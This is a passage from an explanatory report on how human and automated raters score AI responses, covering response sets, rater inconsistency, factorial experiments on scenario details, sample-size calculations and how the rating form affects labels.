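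### The costs of response sets

Response sets take more effort than forced choices because a rater has to consider each option separately instead of stopping at the first one that seems right. Guerdan and colleagues expect this to make human ratings more expensive.

Some raters will still stop after the first answer they think of. Suppose that half of the 40 raters who would accept both answers do this, with 18 ticking only "yes" and 2 ticking only "no". The evaluator then records 58 raters who accept only "yes", 22 who accept only "no" and 20 who accept both. The share who accept "no" falls from 60% to 42%, and the developer releases the pharmacist response after all. Asking about each answer in turn ("Could 'no' be reasonable?") should catch more of these omissions, but it doubles the number of questions. It may also prompt raters to accept an answer they don't find reasonable, because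 the evaluator asked about it.

Response sets also don't provide a single label. If 80% of raters accept "yes" and 60% accept "no", somebody still has to decide whether the response passes. Guerdan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people who use the ratings can choose a rule that suits their purpose. A hospital might reject any response that a quarter of raters could call unsafe, while a researcher studying writing style might tolerate far more doubt. But anyone who publishes a ranking of models has to choose one rule for all of them, and a different rule could change the order.

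Response sets also don't remove disagreements between raters who are each sure of their answer, such as experts with incompatible clinical frameworks, or explain why a rater accepts two answers. One rater might accept both because the question doesn't define "safe", and another because the scenario doesn't give the dose of warfarin. Better instructions would help the first rater, and a fuller scenario would help the second. The evaluator could find out which to fix by asking a short follow-up question, such as "What would settle it?"

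### Raters who change their answers

A rater who finds several scores reasonable but must pick one may pick a different one each time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such changes in two datasets of human ratings. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgments of its responses.

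In the PRISM dataset, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Those scores differed by about 35 points on average. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

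Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these two cases differently. They think a greeting gives people no basis for a real preference, so the scores carry no information about values, and they put 25 of the 44 cases in this category. The answer about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, and the score may depend on which impression comes to mind. They classified 14 cases as preferences that people constructed this way on the spot. A response set could record this uncertainty, since a rater might accept both 54 and 87. It would help less with the greeting, where almost any score is as good as another.

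The researchers selected cases in which the scores differed, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters change their minds. They also compared the ratings one person gave to similar prompts, and found gaps of at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. That count is hard to reconcile with the average gap they report across all 683 pairs, which is 23.7 points. To produce that average, the 136 pairs would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average, far more than the 35 points in the cases the paper describes. The individual examples are therefore better evidence than the overall rate.

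The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, not of AI responses. For three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. In the most extreme case, a person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

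Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording. The rater may instead have treated "maximise power output" as a relevant detail, because it gives the user an ordinary engineering goal. A score of 0 is still hard to defend for a request to disable a reactor's shutdown system, but smaller differences could arise because raters and researchers disagree about which words matter.

Excluding the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Their scores weren't necessarily better, because someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 will look very consistent without having distinguished between them. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore favour people who use only one end of the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would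 improve models trained on the ratings.

Consistency also doesn't show that a rater sees only one reasonable answer. In the 100-rater example, a rater who accepts both answers but always gives the system the benefit of the doubt will say "yes" every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the related point that people who always take "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable scores even if the evaluator meant something else.

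Evaluators could combine the two methods by collecting response sets for a few items and asking for a single score on the same items some weeks later. If a rater first accepts both 3 and 4 and later gives a 4, the two judgments are consistent, even if the rater chose 3 the first time. If the rater later gives a 1, they have probably made a mistake, changed their mind or noticed a different detail, and the evaluator can ask which.

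## Measuring which details move the scores

An evaluator can ask a rater why they gave the same item two different scores, but the rater may not know. In an experiment, which doesn't depend on the rater's memory, the evaluator keeps the AI response the same, changes details in the scenario, and checks whether the scores change.

### One response, eight versions

Suppose an evaluator wants to test three details in the headache scenario: the warfarin, the sister's wedding and the job at a primary school. The AI response is "Yes, you can take ibuprofen. Take it with food and follow the dose on the packet." The test has five steps:

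1. Write a version of the scenario for every combination of details. Three details that can each be present or absent give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions.
2. Attach the same response, word for word, to all eight.
3. Assign raters to versions at random, and show each rater only one version.
4. Give everyone the same instructions and the same scale.
5. For each detail, compare the mean score for the four versions that include it with the mean for the four that don't.

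This is a factorial design, an experiment that varies several details independently. The wedding appears equally often with and without each of the other details. If the wedding and the school always appeared together, the evaluator couldn't tell which one changed the scores.

Each rater sees only one version of a scenario because, as with the paired health questions, anyone who saw two would notice what had changed. Raters can still score many different scenarios. In *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), each crowd worker judged a batch of ten answers to different queries, and the researchers rotated the versions of the answers across batches. That study varied the responses, but the same rotation would work for scenarios. One rater might get the headache scenario with the wedding and another scenario without its filler detail.

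Random assignment matters because raters differ in ways that affect their work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed AI-suggested labels, and their results varied with their attitudes to AI even though the task was objective.

The response has to make sense in every version of the scenario. One that congratulates the sister would confuse a rater whose version leaves out the wedding. The ibuprofen response mentions none of the three details, so it fits all eight versions, but the test then measures only how many points raters take off when the response ignores a detail. To find out whether raters reward a response for mentioning the wedding, the evaluator could keep the wedding in the scenario and vary the response.

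The warfarin and the wedding also serve as controls. Mentioning warfarin should lower this response's score sharply. If it doesn't, the raters may be skimming or unaware of the interaction, and finding no effect from the wedding would mean little. The wedding should make no difference. If it lowers the score by 0.3, filler can move scores in this evaluation, and a similar drop for the school wouldn't be evidence that the user's job is relevant. A clinician should classify the control details before anyone sees the scores.

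The number of versions grows quickly. Six details with two values each give 64 versions, and six with four values each give 4,096. In conjoint surveys, where people choose between options whose features vary systematically, researchers handle this by using a subset of the combinations, chosen so that they can still estimate each feature's effect separately (Brauner, 2026, *From Prompts to Preferences*). Brauner's survey platform allows at most six features, because with more, people tire quickly and the study needs many more participants.

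The platform can also use a language model to turn each combination into a short scenario. This saves work, but the model might add facts or change the tone, so it is safer to insert or remove one fixed sentence per detail.

### How many ratings the test needs

A detail's effect on a model's score is

E = M₁ − M₀,

where M₁ is the mean score with the detail and M₀ is the mean without it. The ranking effect is the difference between the detail's effects on two models, A and B:

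R = E(A) − E(B).

In an earlier invented example, a filler detail lowered model A's score from 4.2 to 3.6 and raised model B's from 3.9 to 4.1. The effects are −0.6 and +0.2, so the ranking effect is −0.8. If both scores had changed equally, the ranking effect would be zero.

Both measures miss a detail that divides raters without changing the mean, so evaluators should also compare the spread of the scores. In the earlier example of five raters who split over the wedding, the standard deviation rose from about 0.45 to 1.10.

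Chance also produces differences between means. Let n be the number of ratings in each cell, where a cell contains all the ratings of one model's response either with the detail or without it. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the standard errors are

SE(E) = s√(2/n) and SE(R) = s√(4/n).

The ranking effect has a larger standard error because it combines four means instead of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ranking effect of size R at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

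n = 4s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / R².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With s = 1 and R = 0.2, n is 784.

| Ratings per cell (s = 1) | Standard error of a detail's effect | Standard error of the ranking effect | Ranking effect detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 784 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3,136 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

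To test one filler detail, the evaluator needs 784 ratings in each of four cells, or 3,136 in total. In a factorial design, the same ratings can test all three details. Eight versions and two models give 16 combinations, so each needs only 196 ratings. The evaluator can also check for dilution by comparing the warfarin's effect on scores with and without the wedding. Combining both models' scores gives this comparison 784 ratings per cell as well.

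A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the wedding has no effect. With 784 ratings per cell and an estimate of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to +0.1, so the evaluator can rule out effects larger than about 0.1 in either direction. Testing many details raises the risk of a false positive. If ten filler details have no effect, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent tests will look significant at the 5% level.

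The formulas also assume independent ratings, but one person's scores tend to be similar. Suppose each rater scores 20 responses, and differences between raters account for a tenth of the variation in scores. If some raters see only scenarios with filler and the rest see only scenarios without it, the evaluator needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many ratings as the formulas give. Rotating the versions so that each rater sees both reduces the number needed, because a lenient rater then raises the scores on both sides of the comparison.

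Even 3,136 ratings of the headache scenario would show only how mentioning this wedding affects the scores of these two responses. To learn how filler affects a whole evaluation, the evaluator should spread the ratings over many scenarios and several responses from each model.

### Experiments that come close

No published factorial experiment appears to have varied the details of a scenario while people scored the same AI response, though one may exist. *Contextualized Evaluations* kept the responses fixed in two of its settings, but added all the context at once, along with a checklist. The toolbox study of health questions showed both versions to the same rater.

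*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) randomly assigned people to one version of a chatbot conversation and asked for their impressions of the chatbot. It varied the response rather than the scenario, changing whether the answer was correct and whether it came with an indicator of its accuracy.

In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026), 727 participants read scenarios about people writing with AI and judged whether the writer needed to disclose it. The researchers varied the text's purpose, four aspects of how the writer had used AI, and whether participants took the reader's or the writer's perspective. When the writer let the AI take the lead, participants taking the reader's perspective saw more need for disclosure, while those taking the writer's saw less. Averaging the two groups could have hidden this difference, just as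 averaging over two models can hide the effect of a detail that helps one and harms the other. However, participants judged a writer's duty to disclose AI use, not the quality of an AI response.

### When one detail changes beliefs about others

A detail can change the scores for reasons the evaluator didn't intend. A rater who reads that the user takes warfarin may also picture someone elderly, with heart disease and a clinic that checks their blood regularly. The age and heart disease could make ibuprofen seem more dangerous, and the regular checks could make it seem less so. The measured effect of mentioning warfarin combines the effects of these beliefs with the effect of the drug interaction. This violates information equivalence, the condition that Dafoe and colleagues defined. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the groups of raters similar but not the users they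 imagine.

Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found that researchers showed awareness of the problem in only 14% of them. They argue that the problem follows a predictable pattern, because people know roughly which facts go together in the real world and adjust their beliefs to match. An evaluator can therefore list what is more common among people who take warfarin, then ask raters what they believe about the user. Dafoe and colleagues call this a placebo test. The best questions are about facts that could affect the score but that the detail could not have caused. The user's age is a good choice, but bruising is a poor one because warfarin can cause it.

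Not every evaluator needs information equivalence. Someone deciding whether to delete the primary school from a scenario only needs to know how much mentioning it changes the scores, whatever raters infer from it. But an evaluator who claims that raters hold AI systems to a different standard when the user is a teacher has to rule out that they were reacting to the sex or income they imagined the teacher had.

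General instructions and stated background facts did not solve the problem in the experiment about a country building a nuclear bomb. Dafoe and colleagues also tried what they call an embedded natural experiment, a story in which chance decides the fact under study. Everyone read about a fragile democracy whose president had been shot. In one version he died and the army took over, while in the other he survived and the country stayed democratic. This gave readers less reason to think the democracy was richer or more Christian than the dictatorship. Background beliefs differed much less between readers of the two versions than when the scenario stated background facts, even for beliefs about those facts.

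In the headache scenario, the user could mention joining a medical trial that randomly assigned half its patients to warfarin and half to no blood thinner. Raters would then have reason to imagine the same illness and a similar age in both versions.

This remedy has limits too:

- Readers can draw conclusions from the random process itself. In a study of 1,003 people, a firm gave out free childcare places by lottery, but those who read that they had won still held somewhat different beliefs about the firm from those who had lost. The text didn't give the odds, so the losers may have assumed that there were few places. The headache scenario would need to state that half the patients received warfarin.
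- The result applies to a narrower situation. Someone in a medical trial probably has a nurse to call, so raters might tolerate a weaker warning than they would for an ordinary user.
- The chance event can have effects of its own. Readers might sympathise with a president who survives a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a reversed story, in which a dictator's death led to democracy, and got a similar estimate of democracy's effect.
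- Some facts don't result from chance in any believable story. The researchers found it difficult to imagine a process that assigns race at random, so the remedy is of little use for many of the identity details in health questions.

When no such story is available, Dafoe and colleagues recommend stating the background facts, but this can make the problem worse. Suppose every version gives the user's age as 25. Warfarin is unusual at that age, so raters may infer a more serious illness than they would for a 75-year-old. Each added fact also makes it harder to keep all the combinations believable.

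Evaluators can instead measure how much of an effect depends on a particular belief. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving some participants the missing fact and withholding it from others. Suppose mentioning warfarin lowers the score by 1.0 when the scenario omits the user's age, but by 0.7 when every version gives the age as 41. Beliefs about age could then account for the 0.3 difference. This estimate is reliable only if stating the age doesn't change what raters infer from the warfarin about other facts, such as the user's illness.

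### Longer scenarios and weaker effects

Background facts also make a scenario longer, and extra context weakened the effects in the trade and nuclear experiments by Brutger and colleagues. The trade experiment described a deal that affected the number of jobs in the United States and another country. Charged context, which can change how people react to the key fact, significantly weakened the effect of the job numbers. Filler did not weaken it significantly, but that doesn't prove filler is harmless.

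In the nuclear experiment, people read that a conventional attack had either a 45% or a 90% chance of success, and said whether they would support using nuclear weapons instead. The success rate affected their support less in the original, detailed scenario than in a shortened one. Extra context never reversed an effect in either experiment.

The facts an evaluator would add to control raters' beliefs, such as the user's illness or access to a doctor, are almost always emotionally charged. They may therefore make the effect of mentioning warfarin easier to interpret but harder to detect. If a ranking effect shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, the evaluator needs four times as many ratings to detect it.

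Brutger and colleagues recommend sparse scenarios for showing that an effect exists, and more detailed ones for learning how much it matters alongside everything else people notice. Evaluators usually need to know how much a detail matters, so they should test it in scenarios as long as the ones their raters normally read.

The same paper found no evidence that describing a situation as hypothetical changed the results of any of its three experiments. Evaluators can probably tell raters that the users are invented without affecting the scores much, although the participants in those experiments judged policies, not AI responses.

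### The rating form can also move the scores

Scores can change even when the scenario and the response stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* by randomly assigning 917 people to five versions of a form for labelling hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. They collected three judgments of almost every tweet on each version, for a total of 44,900 across all five.

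| Version of the form | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

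The labelling form alone changed the share of tweets labelled offensive by up to 7.4 percentage points and the share labelled hate speech by up to 6.7. People who labelled offensive language on their second pass through the tweets found less of it than people who labelled it on their first. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have made the second set of labels less accurate.

They also compared the majority labels from different forms. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.63 and 0.74 for offensive language and between 0.48 and 0.60 for hate speech. The form may not have caused all of this disagreement, because two groups of three people would often reach different majorities even with the same form. The difference in the overall shares is better evidence of the form's effect.

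In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, judgments also changed with the order of the items. Neither study involved people scoring AI responses, but evaluators should still randomise the order and use the same form for every version of a scenario. They could also vary the form within the experiment to see whether the wedding affects scores more on one form than another.

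Automated judges may be even more sensitive to the form. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets in a factorial experiment with 12 task designs. The designs varied how the two questions were combined, whether the model saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design.

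Repeating the same task gave consistent labels, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. An evaluator who only reruns one prompt could therefore greatly overestimate how stable an automated judge is. The standard deviation between task designs was about 5.6 percentage points for the models and 2.7 to 3.3 for the people in the earlier study. This comparison is rough because the people and the models worked with different sets of designs.

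The effects also varied from model to model. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. Evaluators who test filler details on one automated judge can't assume that the results will hold for another.

### Asking raters what they used

Raters don't always know which details affected their scores, so asking them may mislead, though it would be much cheaper than collecting thousands of ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises earlier research in which the importance people said they gave to different facts only partly matched the importance estimated from their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson, in a work the paper cites, argued that people explain their judgments with plausible theories about what should have mattered. For example, a rater who believes that weddings are irrelevant may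 sincerely deny having taken points off a response for ignoring one.

Chen and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to compare what raters of AI responses said they valued with how they scored the responses. Before talking to any chatbot, 1,396 people said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, were to them. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features the survey hadn't asked about, including length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

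People who said they valued a quality tended to favour models that other participants considered strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on the text measure of that quality. Specific requests in written feedback were more informative about individual features. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more.

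The study was about features of the response, so it doesn't show how well raters can report their use of scenario details. But it gives evaluators a reason to ask specific questions, such as "Did you take points off because the response didn't mention the wedding?" Evaluators would probably learn less about how a rater treated the wedding by asking generally what matters in a good response.

The evaluator could have every rater score some scenarios with filler (the users' personal news) and some without, then ask whether the news affected their scores. If the filler changes scores by the same amount among raters who say yes and raters who say no, their answers don't show who relied on it.

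This comparison works better for groups than for individuals. If one person scores 25 scenarios with filler and 25 without, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.28, which is too large to detect most plausible effects. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem because their participants had a median of only six conversations each. Using information about each person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

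Evaluators can still learn things from raters' reports that the scores don't show, such as why raters split over the wedding. A rater may also write that people on warfarin are usually elderly, which gives the evaluator a reason to run the test again with the user's age stated.

Asking raters about details before they score can change their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators completed an extra step designed to draw on their lived experience. Their mean harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for 44 annotators who skipped the step, which also changed which groups they thought the items targeted. Evaluators should therefore ask about details only after raters have finished scoring and, given the results of the dilution experiments, shouldn't announce the questions in advance.
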